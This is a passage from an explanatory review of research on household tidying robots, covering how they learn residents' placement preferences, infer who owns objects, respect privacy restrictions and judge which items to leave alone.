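Real arrangements are also less regular than generated ones. For PARSEC, a benchmark built from people's choices, Ramachandruni and Chernova hired online workers to stock a pantry or fridge, arrange a bathroom cabinet or dresser, or decorate a display shelf. They kept the data of 72 people, who each arranged six sets of objects in one of 15 environments. The objects came from 93 categories. To make a test example, the researchers treat one of a person's six arrangements as the goal and remove some or all of its objects.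 The robot sees what remains, along with the other five arrangements, and has to put the missing objects back. Removing different objects each time produced about 110,000 examples, but they all come from 432 arrangements, so they are far less varied than 110,000 separate arrangements would be.

People were less consistent than the rules researchers write for them. One person kept peanut butter on different shelves at different times, though they preferred it near the bread. Ramachandruni and Chernova designed a method called ContextSortLM to allow for this. A language model first writes rules for each of the five earlier arrangements, much as TidyBot does. It then merges them into one record that can list several acceptable places for the same object. Finally, it uses this record and a description of what is on the shelves now to choose a place for each new object.

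Collin and Ayub later used PARSEC to compare several methods with their own system, APOLLO, which uses a small model trained on one person's arrangements and queries a language model when it is uncertain. The table also includes two results from Ramachandruni and Chernova for the same kind of test, which uses a type of furniture the trained models haven't seen.

| Method | Evidence about the person | Placement accuracy (percent) |
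|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | Five past arrangements and the current one | 61 |
| ContextSortLM | Five past arrangements and the current one | 59 |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | Five past arrangements and the current one | 53 |
| TidyBot variant | One past arrangement, chosen at random | 44 |
| ConSOR | The current arrangement | 31 |
| Collaborative filtering | Past arrangements | 28 |

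The three methods that combine past and present did best. APOLLO scored slightly higher than ContextSortLM, and its small model scored 59 percent without a language model. The language-model results for the other methods come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the table doesn't show how well a current model could do with the same evidence.

### How 91 percent became 44

TidyBot scored lower on PARSEC partly because real people's preferences differ from tidy rules. ConSOR, which was also first evaluated on a rule-based test, had an even larger drop, but on a stricter test in which one mistake failed the whole scene.

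The PARSEC version of TidyBot also received less information. Instead of two examples for every receptacle, it got one of five past arrangements, chosen at random. Each arrangement contained a different set of objects, so the chosen one might have included nothing like the object in the robot's hand. The method also ignored what was on the shelves at the time. If Ana has moved all her mugs from the left shelf to the right one, a robot following last month's rule will put the next mug on the left shelf.

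Similar shelves make this worse. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that people with several similar shelves care more about which things sit together than about which shelf they use. When the furniture was empty or nearly empty, all the methods were better at grouping objects than at choosing the exact shelf. A robot may group the mugs correctly and still be marked wrong for putting them one shelf too low.

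More evidence helps, but even the best method disagreed with the person about 39 percent of the time. APRICOT read all five past arrangements and the current one, and scored nine points more than the TidyBot variant. ContextSortLM, which also allowed several valid places, scored six points more than APRICOT. The methods differ in other ways too, so these gains are only a rough guide to how much each kind of evidence helps.

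Some of those disagreements may not matter, because PARSEC counts only the place the person chose on that occasion as correct, even if they would have been happy with another. To check the scores against human judgment, Ramachandruni and Chernova showed 108 online raters a person's past arrangements and asked them to judge four methods' attempts at a new one. When the furniture had different kinds of surface, 61 percent of raters thought ContextSortLM's arrangement matched the person's preferences perfectly, compared with about 40 percent when the shelves were identical. The raters' rankings showed few reliable differences between methods, which suggests that they tolerated a fair amount of variation. They were less forgiving when an irrelevant object took up an easily reached shelf or a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer.

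A robot that uses the current arrangement can also be misled by other people's mistakes. ContextSortLM, for example, can be misled by a coffee mug that somebody once left in the fridge. Collin and Ayub measured the effect of such errors in computer-generated rooms by putting two of ten visible objects in the wrong place. ContextSortLM's accuracy fell from 24.3 to 22.9 percent, and the accuracy of their small model hardly changed. These scores were low even without the errors, but the drop was much smaller than the differences between methods.

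### The reasons behind a placement

A robot could also consider why people put things where they do. Fashae and colleagues studied how their four considerations (space, reach, related objects and other people's expectations) relate to satisfaction with an arrangement. The 63 participants arranged each room once from scratch and once by changing an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and filled in the questionnaire about their reasons.

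People who reported paying more attention to space or to related objects tended to be happier with the result. An increase of one standard deviation on either measure went with about three times the odds of higher satisfaction. For ease of reach, the odds nearly doubled. The link with other people's expectations was weaker and could have arisen by chance. Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense rules out unsafe or absurd places, and that personal priorities decide among the several reasonable ones left. The results are consistent with this, though they rest on people's own accounts of their reasons.

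The layouts varied widely. On average, two people arranging the same objects put roughly four in ten in the same receptacle, a score of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no placements in common) to 1 (identical layouts). They agreed more in the kitchen, where the sink and stove limit the sensible choices, than in the living room.

Knowing someone's priorities may help a robot choose where to put things, but the evidence for this is thin. The researchers gave a planner the weights from four participants' questionnaires and compared its layouts with the participants' own. It matched 90 and 80 percent of placements for the two people in kitchens, and 60 and 40 percent for the two in living rooms. The lowest score was for someone who rated all four considerations equally, which gave the planner little guidance. Because only one person had each pattern of priorities, the study can't separate the effect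 of the weights from the effect of the room.

### Fixed places and changing habits

Some objects hardly need personalising. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot should look for lost things, which depends on where people leave objects rather than where they want them. They asked 200 people to say where they keep 15 everyday items and to rate how fixed each item's place is, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets had the most fixed places. Mugs were in the middle, and chargers moved around a lot.

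A system called PerSim makes one guess from where people in general keep an object and another from the resident's answers to a short personality test. It then combines the two using a score for how fixed the object is. At 4.3 or above, it uses only the general guess, and at 3.8 or below, only the personal one. In between, the personal guess gets a weight of (4.3 − score) / 0.5, so the two guesses count equally for an object that scores 4.05.

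In simulated homes, using residents' personalities raised the share of correct first guesses about the room from 47.8 to 61.0 percent for the objects that move most, but made almost no difference for those with fixed places. However, a language model had generated the residents' movements from their personality scores, so the data already contained some link between the two. Real people also compared the personal and general guesses without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose the personal guess 36 percent of the time for the objects that move most and 28 percent for those with fixed places. Personal information was more useful for objects that move, as Li and colleagues expected, but people usually preferred the general guess even for those.

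A tidying robot also has to distinguish between objects that stay in one place within each home and objects that have the same place in every home. Toothbrushes are probably both. Medicines may be different, since a family may always keep them in the same cupboard even though Housekeep's annotators disagreed about where they belong. For an object like that, a general guess is poor, but seeing it once in Ana's home could be enough. A charger is harder because Ana may want it returned to a drawer or may like having it wherever she last used it, and the robot can't tell which from a record of where it turns up.

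Even fixed places can change when someone buys a new cabinet or takes up baking. Abdo and colleagues showed that a robot can respond quickly. When they moved the coffee from beside the tea to beside the flour, the method switched to putting the cake mix and sugar on separate shelves. That is useful if Ana is reorganising her kitchen, but not if Ben just put the coffee there in a hurry. A robot could wait to see whether the coffee keeps returning to its new place before it moves anything else. Knowing who moved the coffee would also help, because these methods treat each set of shelves as the work of one person, and Ana and Ben share theirs.

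## Working out whose things are whose and who may decide

Ana's robot may have learned that navy shirts go in the closet, but the next navy shirt it finds could be Ben's. In that case it should follow Ben's preference, and it shouldn't put the shirt in a charity bag just because Ana is clearing out the wardrobe. A camera can't show who owns a shirt, so the robot has to infer the owner from what people say and do, and then infer what the owner would allow.

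Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns who owns which objects and the norms for handling them. They tested it in simulation and demonstrated it on Baxter, a two-armed robot that sorted objects on a table.

### Owners, rules and exceptions

The system stores information about ownership in three parts. One is a list of the probabilities that each person owns each object. The probabilities for an object can add up to more than 1 because people share things. For example, a robot might put Ana's probability of owning the sofa blanket at 0.9 and Ben's at 0.8.

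Another part is a set of ownership norms, rules that forbid an action on an object because of who owns it. For example, `forbid trash if ownedBy any` means the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. Rules can also depend on an object's colour or the area it is in.

The last part is a list of permissions that record exceptions. Each one allows or forbids one action on one object. In Tan and colleagues' example, a robot may handle all of Blake's possessions except a favourite pencil.

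The robot is rarely sure who owns something, so it is rarely sure whether a rule applies. Suppose it is 75 percent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows. The rule against throwing away people's belongings then has a 75 percent chance of applying to the wallet. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that chance is above a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 80 percent, it would throw the wallet away, so setting the threshold needs as much care as writing the rules.

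### Learning from a reprimand

Tan and colleagues' system can learn three things from a short reprimand. If a robot reaches for a mug that nobody seems to be using and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!", the system records an ownership claim (the mug is Casey's), a permission (the robot may not pick up this mug) and a norm (the robot may not pick up Casey's things).

In the demonstration, a user asked Baxter to clear the table, then stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying it was theirs. Baxter finished clearing the table without touching the other red objects because it had correctly predicted that they belonged to the same person. The system predicts ownership from an object's position, its colour and how recently each person handled it. Colour was a good clue on that table, but it would be a poor one in a home where Ana and Ben both own red things.

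People often forbid something without giving a reason, so the system also has to find rules that explain permissions for individual objects. Suppose the robot may not pick up Ben's headphones or Ben's notebook, but may pick up Ana's notebook and a pen that nobody owns. The system starts with the broadest rule, which forbids picking up anything. That rule wrongly forbids Ana's notebook and the pen, so the system tries adding conditions about owner, colour and area, and looks for the version that forbids the fewest allowed objects. The rule "Don't pick up Ben's things" fits all four examples.

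If Ben later lets the robot take a shirt from the laundry corner, the rule is too broad. The system looks for an exception that covers the shirt and as few forbidden objects as possible, and adds it to the rule. The robot still may not pick up Ben's things unless they are in the laundry corner.

The system treats rules that people state outright a little differently, narrowing them if they conflict with permissions it already has but not broadening them. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but almost never means that the robot should leave everyone's stuff alone. This approach is reasonable, but every narrowing gives the robot more freedom than the person's words did. A household robot could reduce the risk of misinterpreting someone by repeating the narrower rule to them before acting on it.

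### Twenty blocks and three owners

The simulated tests used 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks and nobody owned the other five. The system had to learn three rules from permissions for individual blocks: do not throw away owned blocks, do not pick up the second person's blocks, and do not collect red blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether an action was allowed, averaged over 100 trials.

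| Blocks with known permissions | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.842 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.761 |

A robot that allowed everything would score 0.583, so the system learned something even from five blocks. But these accuracies include many easy cases in which the action was allowed. Tan and colleagues also report an F1 score, which is 0 for a robot that recognises no forbidden actions and 1 for a robot that recognises all of them without false alarms. When ownership was certain, this score fell from 0.995 to 0.523 as examples of permissions became scarce. With only five examples, the learned rules also tended to differ from the real ones, because many rules fit so few examples.

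In another test, the system started with no rules and had to throw away every block it was allowed to. A simulated person corrected it whenever it tried to throw away a protected block or left an unprotected one, and named the owner when that mattered. The system made 6.3 mistakes on average. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 15, one for each block that somebody owned. When the task was to collect the blocks, the system again averaged 6.3 mistakes, compared with 8.75 for the robot that assumed everything was allowed.

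The robot learned quickly, but the simulated person caught every mistake. If the robot heard no correction, it recorded its own guess as a true permission. In a home, it might hear no correction because everyone is at work.

### What an objection reveals

An objection can also help a robot work out whether something has an owner. Tan and colleagues open their paper with the observation that a robot should throw out an empty soda can but not an unopened one. Suppose Ana's robot is about to throw away the unopened can, and it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that somebody owns it. If somebody does, a resident would certainly object. If nobody does, a resident would still object with a probability of 0.1, perhaps because the robot is using the wrong bin. Ana objects. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that somebody owns the can is:

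(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.3 / 0.37 ≈ 0.81

With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would have thrown the can away before the objection, and would leave it alone afterwards.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1, which Tan and colleagues' system calculates from the other rules it has. If none of those rules would explain an objection, the figure is 0, and a single objection raises the probability that the can has an owner to 1. If the system already has a rule against throwing away any can, the figure is 1, and the objection leaves the probability at 0.3. A robot with few rules will therefore tend to be too confident about ownership.

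The robot could also be wrong about the rules. If someone stops it from throwing away an object that probably has no owner, either the object does have an owner or the household has a rule the robot hasn't learned. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh these explanations, so they used a rough test. If more than 10 percent of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

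Silence is weaker evidence than an objection. Suppose Ana notices what the robot is doing only half the time. The chance that she says nothing is 0.5 if somebody owns the can and 0.95 if nobody does. Her silence lowers the probability that somebody owns it from 0.3 to about 0.18. If nobody is home, silence shouldn't change the probability.

### Allowed unless forbidden

Tan and colleagues' system allows every action that no rule or permission forbids. They chose this default for simplicity. It also makes the robot useful on its first day, and people can state a few prohibitions more quickly than permissions for everything in a home.

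The drawback, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated with the vase, is that nobody can list every prohibition beforehand. Rueben and Smart (2016) observe that even fetching a cup involves many things not to do, such as crushing it or hitting someone on the way. Ana probably won't think to forbid the robot from throwing away scraps of paper with numbers on them until it has thrown one away.

The opposite default forbids every action that nobody has allowed. By our calculation, a robot that refused to throw anything away in the tests with the blocks would have made five mistakes, one for each block without an owner, compared with 6.3 for the system that learned. All five would be undone chores that somebody could finish later. But in the collecting task, a robot that refused to do anything would have made 11.25 mistakes on average, more than the robot that allowed everything. Forbidding by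 default is a better choice when most objects are off limits or when mistakes are hard to undo, and throwing things away often meets both conditions.

A robot that waits for permission also learns more slowly. It attempts very little, so residents rarely have a reason to correct it, and they have to give it permission without being prompted. A robot that assumes everything is allowed by default gets plenty of corrections, but only by doing things residents didn't want.

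A designer can set a different default for each kind of action. For example, the robot could pick things up from the floor freely but need permission to open, dismantle or throw away anything. Ana could give it general permission to open the sock drawer and the closet and to recycle empty cans, without listing individual objects. With those settings, the robot would handle the sock, the shirt and the empty can as Ana wants, and it would not touch the scrap of paper. It might still pick up the half-built Lego car, which is on the floor and could fall apart in its gripper. Such defaults prevent many serious mistakes, but the robot still has to recognise objects that need special treatment.

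### Using something is not owning it

In the simulation with the blocks, people handled their own blocks about once every 10 seconds and other people's about once every 1,000 seconds, so recent use was an excellent clue to ownership. It is much less reliable at home. Ana may touch every mug Ben owns when she empties the dishwasher, while Ben may not touch his skis for ten months. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Is This?* that a child at a computer may only have borrowed it. Their system, COIN, asks residents about ownership when it is unsure, as does an earlier system called ActOwL.

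A robot can avoid some of these mistakes by collecting evidence over a longer time. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, describe a robot that records how people use things and works out from this who owns them. To recognise people and objects it has seen before, its software compares faces, bodies and the appearance of objects with earlier sightings, and uses location to tell similar pieces of furniture apart. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then identifies what each person is doing with each object. The robot stores the person, object, action, place and time.

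When someone asks whose mug it is, a language model searches these records and must answer with a person's name, "shared" or "unknown". It is instructed to give more weight to specific actions, such as drinking from the mug, than to holding it or standing near it. It also considers how often and how recently the person used the mug, and whether they did so in several places. The answer should be "shared" if several people have used the mug, and "unknown" if the evidence is weak or contradictory. The robot works out the answer afresh each time, so the answer can change if Ana gives Ben the mug.

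A tidying robot benefits from being able to answer "unknown" when asked who owns an object, because it can then leave the object alone instead of acting on a poor guess. The answer "shared" is harder to act on. It could mean that either resident may decide where the blanket goes, or that both must agree before the robot throws it out. "Shared" could also be wrong. If Ana often borrows Ben's headphones, the record will show two users, but Ben may still be the only person who can give them away.

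Huber and colleagues tested COOL's reasoning with 79 questions about an invented day in an office. A language model generated the log of the day, and the researchers corrected anything implausible. COOL answered 89 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 37 percent for a language model that received the log as plain text. However, most of the questions were about where things were or who had used them, and only five were about ownership. COOL answered all five correctly, but without the records of people using objects, it averaged 33 percent on them.

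The log was free of the mistakes a real camera makes, so the researchers also ran the system on three hours of a television sitcom and asked 30 questions about ownership. It answered 84 percent correctly. Accuracy hardly changed when they deleted 40 percent of the sightings, but it fell to 61 percent when they deleted 60 percent. It fell to 50 percent when they made the system persistently confuse people with one another. A home robot that confuses two brothers will therefore have trouble working out which of them owns what. An answer counted as correct only if it named the owner or rightly called the object shared, so this test doesn't show whether the system says "unknown" when it should.

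In the real-robot trials, which took place in an office, a four-legged Spot had to go to objects such as a particular person's backpack. It succeeded in 37 of 40 runs that involved ownership, including runs with two similar backpacks. The researchers had loaded the necessary observations into its memory beforehand, and it only had to stop within a metre of the right object. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that one office with few people and objects is a limited test. A home would probably be harder because couples mix their things together, while office workers tend to keep theirs at their own desks.

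### What residents can put off limits

To learn about ownership this way, a robot must keep a record of who did what, where and when. During a four-and-a-half-hour run in four rooms, Huber and colleagues' robot chose to spend more time in the rooms where people were active, which gave it more evidence but also meant it spent more time watching people. The robot stores text and numerical descriptions of appearance instead of raw images, but the researchers note that these descriptions can still identify people. They obtained everyone's consent, and recommend that shared spaces also have limits on what the robot collects, who can see the data and how long the robot keeps it.

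Residents can also tell the robot directly which items are off-limits, so that it doesn't have to guess. An off-limits item is an object or area that the robot must not act on in at least some ways, even if no one has told it so. Current products let residents set several kinds of restrictions, many meant to control what remote operators can see.

Owners of NEO, a humanoid home robot made by 1X, can schedule one of the company's staff to guide it remotely through chores it can't yet do alone. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, an app lets owners set the times when an operator may take control, and 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can block any remote control they haven't approved, though 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that a security breach is always a risk. The robot's ears light up blue when an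 operator takes over, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

Owners can also mark no-go zones. The Robot Report says NEO will never enter them, while Ynetnews says it is not allowed to enter them under remote control. If the narrower description is right, the robot could still enter Ana's bedroom on its own, with its cameras on. Anyone judging such a product should test the zones both under remote control and when the robot is acting on its own.

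Even a zone that works perfectly is too coarse for many household restrictions. Ana may want the robot to pick up clothes in the bedroom but never open the drawer by the bed. Blocking the whole room would also stop the robot from picking up the clothes. She needs a rule about an action in a place, such as "don't open anything beside the bed", and Tan and colleagues' system can store similar rules. A cautious designer could also make every closed drawer off limits until a resident gives permission, since people often close drawers to keep things private.

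Permissions for papers need to be even more specific. Ana may be happy for the robot to carry a bank statement to her desk, but not for it to read the balance, store it or show it to an operator. A rule against touching papers would be too strict, and the robot couldn't follow a rule against looking at them because it has to see a paper to pick it up. The robot could process the image onboard, keep only the label "paper", and hide any writing before sending the image to anyone else. Blurring only faces would leave the private information on the page visible.

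Remote operators are also common in newer services. Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that Tau Robotics began a cleaning service there in December 2026, with a person steering each robot from a central location. A person probably has better judgment than current software about a half-built Lego car. But an operator who has never met Ana and Ben knows less about who owns what than a robot that has spent a month in their home, so the operator will need to see Ana and Ben's rules.

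Restrictions can make a robot less useful. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data people give it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers, in which 340 of 870 people said that a robot learning from data collected in their homes sounded awful and a total breach of privacy. Another 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 48 were happy for 1X to train the robot in their homes. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures are only a rough sign of what buyers think.

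These settings mostly protect the robot's owner from outsiders, but residents may also want privacy from each other. 1X advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with an app and a virtual-reality headset. If Ana holds the account, she could use the robot to look round Ben's study while he is out. Ben would need a way to set restrictions that Ana can't remove, so the robot's software has to distinguish between owning the robot and having authority over the whole home.

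### When residents disagree

Tan and colleagues' demonstration shows how easily one person can override another's claim to an object. After the first user had claimed an object, a second user told Baxter to throw it away. Baxter refused and apologised. The second user then claimed to be the object's only owner and repeated the command, and Baxter threw it away.

Baxter had learned not to throw away the first user's things, but once it accepted the newcomer's claim, the object no longer counted as the first user's and the rule no longer protected it. The system can represent shared ownership, and it would have recorded both people as owners if the newcomer had not claimed to be the only owner. But it could not account for the possibility that the newcomer was mistaken or lying, and it didn't check with the first user.

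A safer system would treat a claim as evidence. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that the Lego car is Ben's, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it belongs to a visiting nephew. The nephew says that it is his. If he would claim his own car 90 percent of the time and someone else's 5 percent of the time, the probability that it is his rises to:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

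The claim has made a large difference, but the car is still slightly more likely to be Ben's. The claim might be enough for the robot to let the nephew play with the car, but not to throw it away for him. The robot should avoid doing anything to the car that it can't undo until Ben has had a chance to answer.

Residents can also disagree when everyone knows who owns something. Ben may own the Lego car, but Ana has a fair claim to some clear floor in the living room. Tan and colleagues note that the law often treats ownership as a collection of rights and duties that different people can hold. A household could divide decisions similarly. Ben would decide whether anyone takes the car apart, and either of them could ask the robot to move it intact to another part of the room. If the robot couldn't move it without breaking it, it would have to wait for Ben's decision before acting on Ana's request.

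The same approach gives a simple rule for tidying belongings with a single owner. Ben's shirts go where Ben wants them, even if Ana tells the robot to tidy. Shared mugs are harder. If Ana wants them by the kettle and Ben wants them in a cabinet, a robot that follows the latest instruction could keep moving them back and forth. It would do better to leave the mugs where they are and tell both residents that their instructions conflict. Tan and colleagues leave conflicts between rules to future work, and their system can't represent borrowing, which lets someone use an object for a limited time.

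### When values conflict

Sometimes two things that matter to the same person conflict, such as getting a job finished and being left in peace. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces 8,707 household scenes to test how vision-language models handle such choices. In one scene, a robot assigned to clear a storage area into bins for donation or disposal comes in with an empty bin and finds the owner looking through a box of personal mementos. The robot could carry on, wait or offer help, among other things, and each choice puts a different value first.

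Language models wrote the scenes, the possible actions and the reactions of the people affected, and another model generated the images. The researchers then used language models to label each action with the value it served. They tested ten mostly small vision-language models that robotics researchers use, but not ChatGPT or Gemini.

Han, Kim and Jo first had each model choose the most appropriate action in each scene. They then turned the choices into a weight for each value, so that a value with a weight of 3 would be chosen over a value with a weight of 1 three times out of four. Safety and accommodating people's routines generally had high weights, while privacy and safeguarding sensitive information had low ones. The models didn't necessarily choose wrongly, since the scenes have no single right answer and safety should often come first. But residents who care a lot about privacy shouldn't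 expect these models to give it the same priority by default.

The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 percent of the time when that value matched their usual choice, but only 13 to 25 percent of the time when it conflicted. Random guessing would have been right about 20 percent of the time. Part of the problem was that the models didn't always recognise which value an action served, but even when they did, they followed the instruction in only 16 to 29 percent of the conflicting cases.

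Accuracy in the conflicting cases rose a little, to between 16 and 31 percent, when the instructions named a value particular to the scene instead of a broad one like privacy. Training on other scenes from the set helped much more, raising one small model's accuracy in these cases from 18 to 78 percent. The training scenes came from the same process as the test scenes, so the model may improve less in real homes. Larger models may follow scene-specific instructions better without extra training.

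These results are a good reason not to rely on an instruction like "put privacy first" to keep a robot out of a drawer. Tan and colleagues' system checks its list of permissions before each action, and a robot that plans with a language model can do the same. If Ben has put the study off limits, a separate program can reject any plan the model produces that involves entering it. Such a check is much harder to write for the storage area, where the robot has permission to clear the boxes but the owner has just stopped to look inside one.

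## Recognising what should be left where it is

Ben can put his study off limits in advance, but neither he nor Ana has told the robot anything about the half-built Lego car, so the robot has to work out for itself that the car should stay. It can take a closer look, consider how often people have tidied around the car, or learn from what Ana has chosen not to put away.

### Looking before acting

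Kwon and colleagues built a system to handle a similar case, a detailed Lego sports car on a cluttered desk. Most people would tidy the desk without touching the car. A robot with one photograph of the whole desk may recognise the car only as a toy, particularly if a bag hides part of the car. The system therefore gathers more information about each object before choosing what to do with it.

The system starts with a list of the objects on the desk. For each object, a language model writes a yes-or-no question whose answer would change how the robot should tidy it. In an example from the researchers' prompt, the robot should coil up a loose charging cable but leave one that is charging a device, so the question is whether the cable is connected to anything. The language model then picks a camera angle: front, back, left, right or top. It picks the top for a mug that might have coffee in it.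 The robot takes a close-up from that angle, and a vision-language model answers the question with yes, no or unknown. The system adds the answers to its description of the scene and can repeat the process with new questions. Finally, the language model chooses among five ways to tidy the object, which normally include leaving it as it is.

To test this, Kwon and colleagues turned their photographs of cluttered surfaces into a benchmark called MessySurfaces. Each object has five close-ups, one for each angle the robot can choose, and the correct action is the one most annotators picked. After five rounds of questions, the system chose correctly 27.7 percentage points more often than a version that relied on the list of objects and asked no questions.

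That figure averages results from tests where a person answered the questions and tests where a vision-language model called InstructBLIP did, so it probably overstates what a robot could have done alone. A version that answered its questions from the wide photograph instead of close-ups did only about 6 points worse, and one whose questions didn't have to be relevant to tidying (such as whether a cup has a logo) did about 5 points worse. Either difference could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence for gathering information before acting, but weak evidence for any particular choice of questions or angles.

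InstructBLIP was part of the problem, since its accuracy rose only from 52 to 56 percent with the chosen close-ups, even though people could answer 35.5 percent more questions from them than from the wide photographs. Both InstructBLIP and GPT-4, which generated the questions, are several generations old, and a current model should extract more information from the same photographs.

Newer systems can also choose from more than five angles. *I-Perceive* (2026) describes a model that turns a verbal instruction into an exact camera position and direction. In *INSPECT*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used records from a smart-glasses assistant that helps people assemble machines to train a robot to choose views. The robot looks for whatever detail is still missing, such as whether a gear sits properly in its slot. In tests on real gearboxes, people could fully check a claim about the assembly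 in 41.7 percent of cases after the robot chose a view, compared with 34.8 percent when the camera stayed where it was. A robot inspecting a half-built Lego car may likewise still be unsure after taking another photograph.

### What a photograph leaves out

Better pictures can't settle differences of taste. The MessySurfaces annotators often disagreed with one another, and even a person who could study every close-up sometimes chose differently from the majority. Kwon and colleagues examined nine questions that this person and the system had both got wrong in the same way. A participant attributed eight of the mistakes to a missing preference and suggested what each preference might be. The researchers used one of the eight questions to adjust their prompt, then tested the language model on the other seven with the suggested preferences added. Accuracy rose from zero to 86 percent, or six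 of the seven questions.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the participant was explaining answers that the annotators had already given, and the suggestions don't describe one consistent resident. One allows some dust on objects, but three others allow no sign of dirt. The test shows that a language model can apply a stated preference, but Ana's robot would still have to find out what her preferences are.

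The robot can't tell from a photograph what Ben intends, either. Kwon and colleagues told the language model not to ask whether someone is currently using an object, because a picture can't show that. Loose bricks beside an open instruction booklet would suggest that Ben is still building the car, but they would look the same if he had given up on it months ago.

### Can the robot move it, and should it?

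More recent work shows how much current models can tell from appearance alone. *MessyNav* (Llontop, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that has to clear a path through clutter. Before the robot plans a route, a vision-language model assesses whether it can move each object, given that its gripper can carry only 3 kg, and if so, whether it should. The robot should leave an object alone if it is fragile, carefully arranged, expensive or hard to replace, or if its contents could spill. For example, the robot may push loose toy blocks aside but must go around blocks that a child has built into something. The model also treats objects that belong together as a single unit, so a cart loaded with wine glasses counts as fragile even though an empty cart would not.

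Llontop and colleagues tested these judgements on 217 objects in 100 photographs. Three models from 2025 and 2026 scored 85.7 to 87.1 percent. Judging each object by its category alone scored 66.4 to 69.1 percent, even when the list of categories came from the test itself. A robot that never moved anything would have scored 57 percent.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those on MessySurfaces, which had five options and annotators who often disagreed. This test had only two options, and one expert familiar with the robot supplied the answers. A score of 87 percent still means a mistake on about one object in eight, and going around something harmless counts the same as pushing over something fragile.

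Considering the two questions before making a plan seems to help. In trials with a real robot, the full system reached its goal without an unsafe action in 10 of 15 scenes, compared with 6 of 15 when the same model planned directly from the picture. The gap was smaller in a larger test, where a person judged written plans for 55 scenes and found 62.4 percent of the full system's plans acceptable, against 55.4 percent for direct planning. At night, direct planning did better, with 44.2 percent of its plans acceptable against 29.2 percent for the full system. Llontop and colleagues suspect that poor light hides small details the judgement depends on. If so, a robot that tidies after Ana and Ben have gone to bed may need to turn on a lamp.

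The robot's test for whether to move something is mostly about damage. The unopened drinks can is light, sturdy and cheap, so the robot could move it without breaking any of these rules, even though Ana wants it left on the table. The scrap of paper would probably pass too, because its appearance doesn't show that the number is hard to replace.

Models are less reliable when they also have to consider people's wishes. For *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged whether 3,171 possible robot behaviours were proper, considering matters such as privacy and politeness as well as safety. The models Fang and colleagues tested did worse than people.

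### What earlier tidying left alone

Ana and Ben tidied their home long before they had a robot, so what is still there partly reflects what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for a robot to use this evidence. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a vase in its path. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go around it.

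Shah and colleagues represent Alice's preferences as a list of weights, one for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. Their method calculates how likely the present state of the room would be under different weights:

P(room now | weights) = the sum of P(history | weights) over all histories that end with the room as it is now

A history is a sequence of actions that Alice could have taken since some earlier time. The method assumes that she usually, but not always, chooses actions that suit her preferences. If she didn't mind breaking vases, many of the likely histories would end with a broken vase. An intact vase is more probable if she dislikes breaking vases, so the method gives broken vases a negative weight. The robot combines the inferred weights with the goal Alice gave it and plans a route that satisfies both.

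Penalising a robot for changing the room would also protect the vase, but this can fail badly when some change is normal. In one test with a toy train running around a track, a robot penalised for any difference from the original scene broke the train, because that kept it in the same place. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that the train's position didn't matter but that breaking it did.

In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running. One of the two spare batteries was already gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice was willing to use batteries to run it, and fitted the other one. The penalised robots let the train stop unless their task included keeping it running.

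### Four tidyings and a Lego car

The same reasoning applies to the Lego car, with simpler arithmetic. Suppose somebody has tidied the living room four times since the car appeared and left it there each time. If a resident wants the car left alone, it has a 0.95 chance of surviving each tidying. If nobody does, it has a 0.5 chance, because people don't always get round to clearing everything away. Before considering this evidence, the robot thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The probability that somebody wants the car left alone is then:

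(0.5 × 0.95⁴) / (0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴) = 0.407 / 0.438 ≈ 0.93

The result depends on how differently people treat things they want and things they don't. The table shows, for three kinds of household, how the probability changes as the car survives more often. In the first, an unwanted object has a 0.5 chance of surviving each tidying. In the second, people tidy less thoroughly and the chance is 0.9. In the third, nobody tidies, so everything stays where it is, wanted or not.

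| Times the car has survived | Thorough tidying | Light tidying | No tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

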